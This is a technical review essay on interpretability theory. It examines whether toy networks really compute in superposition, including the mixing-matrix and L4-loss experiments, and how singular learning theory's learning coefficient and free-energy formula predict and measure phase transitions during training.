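Without superposition, the obvious strategy is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and the average of $x^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 whenever it is active. Since half of the 100 features are ignored, the average over all of them is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an error of about 0.06. It also treated all the features alike, with an output of about 1.6 where the right answer was 2.

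The network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" to distinguish it from computation in superposition, because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

The features pass through a fixed random matrix before they reach the neurons, and this detail turned out to matter a great deal. The matrix maps each feature to a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space, and its transpose reads the outputs back. The researchers chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the 50-feature strategy at that width.

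### The mixing matrix

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this embedding changes the task. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, the residual connection delivers $W_E^T W_E x$ to the outputs. This would equal $x$ if the 100 directions were exactly perpendicular, but random directions overlap slightly. The connection therefore delivers $(I - M)x$, where $M = I - W_E^T W_E$, and the neurons have to supply the rest of the target:

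$$x + \text{ReLU}(x) - (I - M)x = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are zero, and the others are typically about 0.03 in magnitude. If the directions for "French" and "dog" overlap by 0.03, an input with "dog" at strength 1 adds 0.03 to the output for "French", which the neurons have to subtract.

This extra work makes a low loss easier to reach. We can see roughly why by writing $\text{ReLU}(x)$ as $x/2 + |x|/2$, which makes the linear part of the target $(\tfrac12 I + M)x$. Without $M$, all 100 directions count equally in this linear part, so 50 neurons must miss half of it. Adding $M$ makes some directions count for much more than others. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions that it only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalues are the factors. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues should run from about −0.7 to 0.5. Adding ½ gives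 factors from about −0.2 to 1.0, and the 50 smallest account for only about 13% of the linear part's squared size. A network can therefore do well by reproducing the linear part along the other 50 directions.

The trained weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read from and write to directions that lie mostly in the roughly 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. The product of the input and output weights preserved about 50 directions and sharply weakened the rest.

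They also tested the role of $M$ directly. A plain one-layer network trained on $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ behaves like the original, so they could choose $M$ freely. On sparse inputs, the network beat a loss of 0.083 with a random $M$ that did not come from an embedding, but not with $M = 0$. The loss fell as the entries of $M$ grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further.

When the researchers trained a network with $M$ and then continued training with $M = 0$, the loss immediately went back to 0.083. This counts against one remaining defence of the original reading, that $M$ merely helps training find a superposition solution that would then work without it.

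Bhagat and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated runs from different random starting weights. They also calculated the 0.083 line for the clean task and did not work out the best strategy without superposition for the task with $M$, so the line is not quite the right comparison there. A solution they built by hand from $M$ alone beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. These gaps do little to weaken the result at $M = 0$, which a later experiment reproduced with ten random starts.

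If the network's 50 neurons were computing 100 ReLUs better than 50 separate neurons could, they should have kept that advantage when the mixing was removed, but they did not. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both the original paper and the one that overturned its suggested interpretation. The later paper refuted a claim about one network and left the proofs about computation in superposition intact.

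### Changing the loss

Lucius Bushnaq, who also co-wrote the original paper, suggested in an online comment that a different loss might help. Sharing neurons tends to replace a few large errors with many small ones, which does little to reduce squared error. For example, an error of 0.5 in one output and errors of 0.1 in 25 outputs both have a total squared error of 0.25. If the loss adds up fourth powers instead, the totals are 0.0625 and 0.0025, so the loss is 25 times lower for the small errors.

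Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this on the clean task, which has no residual connection and therefore no $M$. They measured how unevenly the error was spread by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if a network gets half the features right and ignores the rest. Under squared error it was 0.999. Under every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 between random starts.

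An even spread isn't enough by itself, since a network that always outputs zero also treats every feature alike. The error has to be low too. These are the losses of several alternatives under the fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network:

| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Random network | about 56 |
| 50 features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| 50 features exact, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
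| Hand-designed random code | 1.90 |
| Best hand-designed code | 1.12 |
| Trained network | 1 |

The loss raises errors to the fourth power, which exaggerates the gaps, so a loss 28 times as high corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large. That is still a clear advantage, and mixing can't explain it because $M$ has been removed.

The "codes" in the table describe how the trained network works. Each feature has large positive weights of about 0.34 to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and small negative weights to the others. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. A positive feature activates its own neurons, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. When the feature is negative, only the other neurons respond, and only weakly. The output weights nearly undo the input weights, so the network reads each feature mostly from that feature's own neurons. Because features share neurons, an active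 feature also affects other features' outputs, and the network reduces the resulting error by making every output about 19% too small.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activations that one feature produced on its neurons to those of another feature that uses the same number. For every pair, the second feature became the strongest output. This confirms that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, but the test was unlikely to fail, because the large weights are all fairly similar and moving the activations changes little besides which neurons are active.

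The hand-designed codes are a harder test of the researchers' description. The researchers chose sets of neurons without copying the trained network's sets and used only three adjustable numbers for all the weights. The resulting loss was within 12% of the trained network's. To get that close, they had to assign five neurons to every feature and the same number of features to every neuron, and keep the overlap between sets as small as possible. If their description had missed something important, these networks should have done much worse.

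The result resembles the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which also connects features to small, overlapping sets of neurons. But that construction computes ANDs of yes-or-no features, whereas this network computes a separate function of each continuous feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match "suggestive rather than exact". The construction doesn't give a usable numerical prediction here, because for 100 features and 50 neurons, its formula for the probability of connecting a neuron to a feature gives about 3, and a probability can't exceed 1.

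In the main experiment every feature has its own input and output, so only the computation is in superposition. When the researchers compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before they reached the neurons, the unevenness rose to 0.20, which is a weaker sign of sharing. In a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, it was 0.06. That network still had two functions per neuron, so it doesn't test the theory's claim about how capacity grows with width, the claim that most clearly separates it from its rivals. In both checks the researchers measured only the spread of the errors and did not look for the code.

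The new result does better than the old one on question 1. Bushnaq suggested changing the loss before anyone had seen the outcome, and the reason for the change implied that the network would share neurons among features. But it didn't imply how many neurons each feature would use.

### Other trained examples

Elhage and colleagues had already trained a network in 2022 that computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. They first tried training a network to reproduce its input, but when it had biases, it kept its neurons in the positive range, where a ReLU does nothing. They switched to absolute values because no purely linear network can compute them. They trained this network on squared error, so squared error doesn't always prevent features from sharing neurons. The network also had a bias and a ReLU at the output, which can remove small amounts of interference, and the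 50-neuron network has neither.

Other researchers have trained networks on the ANDs. *Compressed Computation*, which despite its name is about this task and not the 100 ReLUs, used a narrow layer to force neurons to take part in several calculations. The network learned to compute the ANDs with shared neurons, as the theory predicted it could, but it did not share them in the way that the sparse construction predicts. According to *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an online account of the result, every neuron helps to compute every output.

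There is better evidence for the construction by Adler and Shavit, which gives each output its own set of neurons. They report that later work found one of their mechanisms in trained networks. In that 2025 work, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for such sets in the pattern of positive and negative weights. This gives the theory some support, since the mechanism was proposed before it was found, but the evidence concerns the kind of pattern and not its size.

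In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) studied a network with a different task and found a code much like the one for the 100 ReLUs. The network receives a few tokens at random strengths and has to give those tokens equal probability and all others none. Its vocabulary has many more tokens than the space it works in has dimensions. A Bloom filter, a data structure that solves a similar problem, assigns each item a random set of positions, marks the positions of every item in a collection, and counts an item as present if all its positions are marked. It never misses an item in the collection, but it sometimes accepts one outside it whose positions other items happen to have marked.

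The trained network made the same kind of mistake, occasionally giving a high probability to one extra token whose neurons all lay inside the sets of the real tokens. Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities were so nearly equal. The example still shows that networks can learn such codes without a fourth-power loss, since its loss is essentially the one that language models minimise.

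### What a random layer already computes

Hänni and colleagues' result on random weights implies that, when few features are active, probes could read far more combinations such as "French and dog" from a wide enough untrained layer than the layer has neurons. Finding the same in a trained layer would therefore not show that it had learned to compute those combinations.

An untrained layer of 1,000 neurons is wide enough for us to read the AND of any pair of features with few errors. Suppose its weights are standard normal, it has no biases, and two features are active. For any pair, we can add up the outputs of the neurons in which the two features' weights have the same sign, subtract the outputs of the others, and divide by 1,000. The result averages about 0.235 if both features in the pair are active and zero otherwise, with a typical error of about 0.03. A threshold halfway between the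 two averages gives a wrong answer about once in 10,000 readings. With 1,000 features, we can read 499,500 ANDs this way, one for each pair.

A probe's success on a trained layer is therefore weak evidence on question 4 unless the same probe does worse on a random layer. The comparison would be most informative when many features are active. With 20 active features, the signal in this example falls to about 0.06 and the typical error rises to about 0.1, so the probe fails on the random layer. If it still succeeded on a trained layer of the same width, training must have contributed to that success.

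In the 50-neuron case, the random network in the table does very badly, but the hand-designed code, which assigns each feature a random set of neurons, has a loss within a factor of two of the trained network's. Training evidently has to produce sparse sets of neurons and suitable weights, but it hardly matters which neurons go with which feature.

### Language models

Nobody appears to have shown that a layer of a language model computes more functions than it has neurons. Gibson states that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. The closest evidence concerns error correction, which the deeper constructions need to stop noise from building up. It includes the plateaus in GPT-2 small and a separate paper, cited in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and reported error correction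 specific to individual features. The theory would lead us to expect this result but, like the plateaus, it is only weak evidence for computation in superposition.

A direct test would have to identify functions that a layer computes and later layers use, show that a random layer of the same width doesn't provide them equally well, and find more of these functions than the layer has neurons. The toy experiments could skip most of this because the researchers chose the functions in advance.

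## What does singular learning theory say about how networks learn?

Singular learning theory predicts which solution a learner will settle on as it sees more data. The prediction depends on how well each solution fits the data and how much room the weights have to change around it without much loss of accuracy.

### Why networks are singular

A straight line has two parameters, slope and intercept, and changing either gives a different line. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and even a tiny change in the parameters shows up in the predictions. All other models are singular. The usual measure of complexity for a regular model with $d$ parameters is $d/2$.

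Neural networks are singular, partly because rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can leave the outputs unchanged. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Murfet calls this kind of symmetry boring and is more interested in degeneracy that differs between solutions.

A network with a single neuron can show the difference. Suppose it outputs $a\tanh(bx)$, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. If the target is $2\tanh(3x)$, the only solutions are $a=2$, $b=3$ and the same pair with both signs flipped. If the target is zero for every input, any setting with $a=0$ or $b=0$ works, so the solutions form two crossing lines. The network has two parameters in both cases, but the second task only requires one of them to be zero, so the usual count of $d/2 = 1$ overstates the complexity of the solution.

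### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces $d/2$ with a number called the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Take a solution $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is a whole number that affects the volume much less than $\lambda$ does. When $m$ is 1, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$.

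Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from about 0.63 to 0.2. A lower $\lambda$ therefore means that the range of weights with loss below $\epsilon$ shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ decreases.

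We can also read $\lambda$ as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough setting when $\epsilon$ is halved, since halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. For a regular model, the loss near the minimum behaves like a sum of $d$ squares, which gives $\lambda = d/2$. Murfet's example of a singular model has ten parameters, but its loss is a sum of only eight squares, so two parameters are free and $\lambda$ is 4 instead of 5. In the one-neuron network, $\lambda$ is 1 for the target $2\tanh(3x)$ and 1/2 for the zero function.

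The gap between $\lambda$ and $d/2$ can be very large. For example, a network might multiply its input by 100 weights in a row and have to output zero. Its loss is proportional to the square of the product of the weights, so the loss is zero whenever any one weight is zero. The usual measure of complexity, $d/2$, is 50, but $\lambda$ is 1/2, the same as for a single weight.

Watanabe defined $\lambda$ for a model's whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version for the neighbourhood of one solution, so researchers can compare different solutions in the same network. The paper also proves that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave this local coefficient unchanged. The curvature of the loss, an older measure of how flat a minimum is, lacks this property, because rescaling a neuron's weights can change the curvature without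 changing what the network computes.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a spread of belief over all possible weights. After seeing $n$ examples, it multiplies its belief in each setting $w$ of the weights by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to 1. The result is the posterior. Here $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples, where the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Lowering the average loss by 0.01 means about 1% more probability per example, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 examples.

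The free energy of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of the total belief in it before rescaling, so the posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Watanabe's formula gives it as approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the best solution in the region, $\lambda$ is that solution's learning coefficient and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The first term is the cost of poor fit and the second is the cost of complexity. The omitted terms are $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a roughly constant term that includes the effect of the prior.

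The second term comes from the volume law. Settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best one keep a good share of their belief, because $e^{-n \cdot (1/n)}$ is about 0.37, while much worse settings lose nearly all of it. The settings within this range have a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, so the total belief is about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is $nL + \lambda\log n$. For a regular model, this becomes the standard statistical rule of adding $\tfrac12 \log n$ for each parameter.

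### When the learner changes its mind

The fit term grows in proportion to $n$, but the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore win at first and lose later. Suppose the more complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a $\lambda$ that is higher by 5. The two free energies are equal when

$$0.01\,n = 5\log n,$$

which happens at about $n = 4{,}170$.

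| Examples | Penalty for the simple solution's worse fit | Penalty for the complex solution's extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Complex |

The switch is fairly abrupt, with the odds going from ten to one for the simple solution at about 3,900 examples to ten to one against it at about 4,430. The theory's central prediction is that the posterior should make such jumps as data accumulate, moving from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex, more accurate ones. Researchers call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with the freezing of water.

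The prediction could do very well on question 2, because it gives a direction, a sudden change and a number. But the number is sensitive to the inputs. If the gap in $\lambda$ is 4 instead of 5, the switch comes at about 3,230 examples. The constant term matters too. If the gap is 5 but the prior gives the simple solution's region 1,000 times as much probability, the switch moves to about 4,940. Murfet told Filan that the constant term was not negligible in his group's experiments on toy models of superposition.

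The coefficient also affects predictions on new data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a Bayesian learner's expected error exceeds the lowest error the model could achieve by $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\lambda = 50$ and 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.005. This is why people have hoped the theory would explain how networks with millions of parameters can do well on data they haven't seen.

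### Estimating the coefficient

$\lambda$ is known exactly for only a few kinds of network, so researchers usually have to estimate it. Lau and colleagues' method uses the fact that random changes to the weights raise the loss less around a solution with a low $\lambda$.

Suppose we sample weights near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-sL_n(w)}$, where $s = n/\log n$. If volumes follow $\epsilon^\lambda$, an excess loss of $\epsilon$ occurs with density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-s\epsilon}$. Its average is

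$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda}e^{-s\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-s\epsilon}\,d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

Multiplying the average excess loss by $s$ therefore gives $\lambda$. In practice, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network and record its loss at the final weights, $w^*$.
2. Starting from $w^*$, take a small downhill step on a random batch of data. Add a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise.
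3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n/\log n$.

With 100,000 examples, $n/\log n$ is about 8,690. If the loss at the centre is 0.2000 and the average loss is 0.2115, the estimate of $\lambda$ is about 100.

The sampling method in steps 2 and 3 is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. In symbols, each step changes the weights by

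$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left[-\frac{n}{\log n}\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right] + \text{noise},$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{batch}}$ is the slope of the loss on the batch, $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. The noise has variance $\eta$. Lau and colleagues describe how bad settings distort the result:

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | The sampler doesn't spread out in time, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or crash the run |
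| Number of steps | The loss is still rising, so the estimate is too low | No distortion, only wasted computing time |
| Pull $\gamma$ | The sampler can wander into a region with lower loss and make the estimate negative | The samples reflect the pull instead of the loss |

For example, if the loss is $w^2$, the true learning coefficient is 1/2. But if the pull is as strong as the slope of the loss, the samples stay closer to the centre and the estimate falls to 1/4. That is the correct value for $w^4$, so a researcher could mistake a strong pull for a degenerate solution.

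The batch size and the factor $n/\log n$ are also choices. In a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found that sampling with batches was as accurate as using all the data at every step. A smaller factor lets the sampler move farther from $w^*$, to weights with a higher loss. If $w^*$ is not at a minimum because training stopped too early, the sampler can move to weights with a lower loss and produce a negative estimate.

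The main check on the method comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without any ReLUs. Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million parameters. This is impressive because nobody has proved that the sampler should work. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that the usual guarantees require the slope of the loss not to grow too quickly, a condition that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate. They compared five samplers on such networks and found that one that adjusts the step size for each weight worked best.

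Nobody knows the true coefficients of language models, so it is less clear how accurate the estimates are for them. Murfet told Filan that deep linear networks are less degenerate in some important ways than networks with nonlinear steps. He trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value. That seems sensible if researchers keep the sampler's settings fixed. But the switching point in the free energy formula depends on the size of the gap in $\lambda$, so researchers can't predict it from the direction of a change alone.

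### Networks are not Bayesian learners

The formula describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples $n$ grows, but ordinary training increases the number of steps. Murfet says there is no rigorous justification for replacing "more examples" with "more steps". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also calls the link to ordinary training conjectural.

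There are partial arguments for the link. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which gradient descent approximately samples from a version of the posterior. The steps and batches must be small, and the batch noise must vary slowly as the weights change. Even then, moving from one valley to another might take far more steps than anyone would run. Murfet expects the theory to be easier to apply when training could reach either of two similar solutions than when the solutions are far apart.

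Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies noisy gradient descent on a fixed dataset after it has reached zero loss. His analysis covers losses such as $w_1^4w_2^2$, which is zero wherever either weight is zero. The line $w_2 = 0$ has $\lambda = 1/2$, and the line $w_1 = 0$ has $\lambda = 1/4$. He calculates heuristically that a process starting on $w_2 = 0$ drifts along that line until it reaches $w_1 = 0$, and then stays on $w_1 = 0$.

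Larsson's result supports the idea that training drifts towards solutions with a low $\lambda$. But he assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the loss is smooth in a way that the loss of a ReLU network isn't, and he doesn't prove that the process converges to the limit he describes. His result also compares solutions with equal loss, so it doesn't imply that training will give up a simple solution for a more accurate one, as the free energy formula predicts for a Bayesian learner.

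People who know the theory well disagree about how much the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling matters. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doesn't consider it a serious problem, because he thinks experiments show that the two behave much alike. One commenter on his post thinks it matters much more than many people realize, and gives the example of networks trained on modular addition that sometimes memorise the answers instead of learning the general rule.

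### How large does n have to be?

The formula becomes exact only as $n$ goes to infinity. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the formula's errors could be enormous at realistic amounts of data, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. It adds that the guarantees require exact singularities, whereas a real network may have only approximate ones.

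Suppose the loss is $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$. Very close to $w = 0$, the $w^2$ term is larger, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. But the $w^4$ term dominates until the loss falls to about $10^{-8}$, so the posterior behaves roughly as if $\lambda$ were 1/4 until the dataset reaches about 100 million examples. For any smaller dataset, the true value of 1/2 would give the wrong description of the posterior. An estimate from sampling might do better, since the sampler also explores the region where $w^4$ dominates.

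Murfet replied to Skalse that experiments have to settle whether the large-$n$ formula is useful. He had been pleasantly surprised by how well it worked with relatively little data in a toy model, but he considered the question open for large language models.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse's main criticism is that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on new data. With unlimited data, almost any reasonable learner generalises. The puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data, when they could fit the same data with functions that fail on new examples. Skalse argues that networks must be biased towards simple functions, and that singular learning theory doesn't show why a low $\lambda$ should correspond to a simple function.

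His own example was a model that learns polynomials. Murfet wasn't sure which of its solutions had the lower $\lambda$, but he agreed that someone could build an example of the kind Skalse wanted. Lau and colleagues later did so, with a model that has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and outputs

$$w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function, which returns its input, and $f_2$ a random lookup table. If the table is correct, the loss near $w=0$ is proportional to $w^{16}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/16. If the identity function is correct, $\lambda$ is 1/2. The table is therefore the "simpler" function for this model. When the average squared difference between the two functions is 1, about 56% of the possible weights give a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum if the table is correct, but only about 0.13% do if the identity function is correct.

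So $\lambda$ measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set, not how simple the function is in general. Lau and colleagues accept that a bias towards low $\lambda$ can't by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions, and that such an explanation would be circular.

In his answer to Skalse, Murfet said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than seem necessary can generalise at all, apart from the gaps about gradient descent and large $n$. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet still sees progress, because the theory reduces this second problem to explaining why networks reach a low loss and a low $\lambda$, along with another quantity called the singular fluctuation.

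Other replies tried to connect $\lambda$ to simplicity in real networks. One commenter imagined a four-neuron network learning from data produced by a three-neuron network. The spare neuron can be switched off in several ways, which leaves some of its weights free and lowers $\lambda$. The same happens in the one-neuron network above when it learns to output zero. Another commenter argued that Skalse's polynomial model is unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas simpler functions in real networks leave more parts unused.

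These replies make it plausible that a low $\lambda$ goes with simplicity in neural networks, and Skalse thinks it almost certainly does. But he points out that the argument about the spare neuron also assumes that small networks describe real-world data well. He would rather study directly how much of the weight space each function takes up. He thinks that simple functions take up exponentially more of it, and that once someone shows this, singular learning theory adds nothing to the explanation.

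I think Skalse has the better argument about generalisation, and Murfet conceded that some people had taken the theory to explain more than it does. The misunderstanding persists in the host's summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, which states that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. Murfet and Skalse agree that the theory is more promising as an account of sudden changes during learning, which doesn't require $\lambda$ to match anyone's general idea of simplicity.

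### No names for features

The free energy formula doesn't refer to features. If the estimate of $\lambda$ rises from 20 to 25 during training while the loss falls, the network has probably moved to a more complex solution. But the numbers could be the same whether the network learned to recognise French or dogs, and they don't show which neurons or directions changed.

Researchers can narrow down where a change is happening by freezing every weight except those in one attention head and estimating $\lambda$ for that head alone. Murfet calls this a weight-restricted learning coefficient. Researchers have to choose the head in advance. The coefficient can show that the head is changing but not what it does, so they also need to compare the head's behaviour on different inputs or use another method.

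Leaving out features does help with question 3. Unlike superposition theory, the free energy formula needs only losses and learning coefficients, which researchers can estimate without deciding what counts as a feature. However, estimates of the learning coefficient $\lambda$ depend on the sampler and its settings.

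## Has singular learning theory predicted changes inside networks?

When researchers say that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ tracks a network's development, they may mean that sampling estimates $\lambda$ correctly, that $\lambda$ changes when the network's behaviour changes suddenly, or that a change in $\lambda$ shows what the network has learned. The estimates are fairly accurate in small networks where $\lambda$ is known. Several experiments have also found that $\lambda$ changes when behaviour changes suddenly, but there is little evidence that a change in $\lambda$ shows what a network has learned.

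### Networks with a known coefficient

The strictest tests compare estimates with values that theorists calculated independently, as Lau and colleagues did for deep linear networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a simpler linear network in which the calculation takes only a few steps.

The network multiplies a list of 100 numbers by one matrix to get $r$ numbers, then by another to get 100 numbers again. The two matrices have $200r$ weights. But inserting an invertible $r \times r$ matrix between them, together with its inverse, changes the weights without changing the function. This leaves $r^2$ directions free, so

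$$\lambda = \frac{200r - r^2}{2} = 100r - 0.5r^2.$$

Lakkapragada estimated $\lambda$ for 20 values of $r$ and fitted a curve with the terms $87.3r$ and $-0.429r^2$, which are about 13% and 14% smaller in magnitude than the theory's terms. Half the number of weights is $100r$, a straight line, so the curvature is good evidence that the estimator detects degeneracy.

The estimates were too low for polynomials. A polynomial of degree $d$ has $d+1$ coefficients, and changing any of them changes the function, so $\lambda$ should be $(d+1)/2$. A likely explanation is that some coefficients barely affect the polynomial's values on the inputs used. When inputs are restricted to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, $x^{100}$ never exceeds $10^{-30}$, so changing its coefficient has no measurable effect. Some of the polynomials also had degrees up to 1,000 but only 500 training examples. The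 estimator seems to have measured how many coefficients the data constrained, which can be far fewer than the $d+1$ that would matter with unlimited data. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on such an interval, but this can't be right, because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points.

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face with $p$ hours, is a harder test because it requires a nonlinear network. At a 2023 hackathon in Melbourne, a team estimated $\lambda$ for networks that had learned this task with different prime values of $p$. The estimates grew in proportion to $p$, as the theory implied, but were about twice the value calculated for a single circuit (one self-contained mechanism for the addition). The team later suggested that the sampler might explore two circuits at once. All the networks had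 at least four circuits, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

The team also trained networks on random tables of answers, which they could only memorise. Here $\lambda$ grew roughly in proportion to $p^2$, as did the number of memorised examples. This result is more informative than the straight line for addition, because the number of weights grows in proportion to $p$ in both cases and so can't explain why $\lambda$ grew much faster for memorisation. The team trusted the quadratic pattern mainly for values of $p$ up to 25, since the networks did not memorise larger tables as well.

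In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for modular addition in networks whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the outputs unchanged, so one direction per neuron is free. With $K$ neurons, the formula is

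$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

The final estimates grew linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts. But half the number of weights, $3pK/2$, also grows linearly with both. For $p = 53$ and 1,024 neurons, the formula gives 80,896 and half the number of weights is 81,408. Almost the same prediction could be made without singular learning theory, so the result does badly on question 4 (whether rival accounts give a different value).

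The formula also seems to give too high a value for a network of this size, because it implies that the data constrain 161,792 directions, but the full addition table contains only $53^3 = 148{,}877$ output values. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ will be lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer than $K$ neurons. Unless someone counts those neurons independently, this allowance could explain almost any shortfall.

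The hackathon team used a different kind of network and found a different effect of width. Its largest network was more than three times the size of its smallest, but $\lambda$ rose by a much smaller factor. Both results could be correct for their own designs. They show that $\lambda$ for a task depends heavily on the network that learns it, so a value from one design doesn't transfer to another.

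### From pentagons to hexagons

Chen and colleagues used a toy model of superposition with six features and two dimensions to test the theory's central prediction, a jump from a simpler solution to a more accurate one. They could calculate the loss and $\lambda$ for several of the model's solutions.

The network has 12 weights and six biases, or 18 parameters. Rotating all the features together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that can affect it. For a hexagon, which represents all six features, all 17 matter and $\lambda$ is half that number, 8.5. A pentagon represents only five features. Slight changes to the sixth feature's two weights and bias don't affect the loss, so only 14 directions matter and $\lambda$ is 7.

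| Solution | $\lambda$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outputs zero for the missing feature | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, outputs the missing feature's average | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the first pentagon when it has few examples and the hexagon when it has many. The second pentagon has the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon but a larger error, so the learner should prefer it only if the terms that the formula omits favour it.

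We can estimate where the switch should occur. In Chen and colleagues' probability model, the relevant loss is half the squared error, so the two free energies are equal when

$$0.01028\,n = 1.5\log n,$$

which gives about 1,010 examples. The omitted terms make this figure uncertain. If the prior gave the pentagon's region ten times as much probability as the hexagon's, the switch would come at about 1,270 examples. If it gave the hexagon's region ten times as much, it would come at about 740.

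Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and report finding the main transition they had predicted from the calculated coefficients. This is the theory's best result on the five questions, because they knew the features, they calculated $\lambda$ from the geometry of the solutions, and the theory gave a specific prediction of which solution should replace which. The mathematics guarantees such a switch only with enough data, so finding one at a testable sample size was informative.

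The result for ordinary training is weaker. During gradient descent, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimate of $\lambda$ rose with each drop. Chen and colleagues proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that each of these jumps between solutions has an underlying switch that a Bayesian learner would also make as its data grew. A jump with no corresponding Bayesian switch would contradict the hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't specify when in training a jump should happen.

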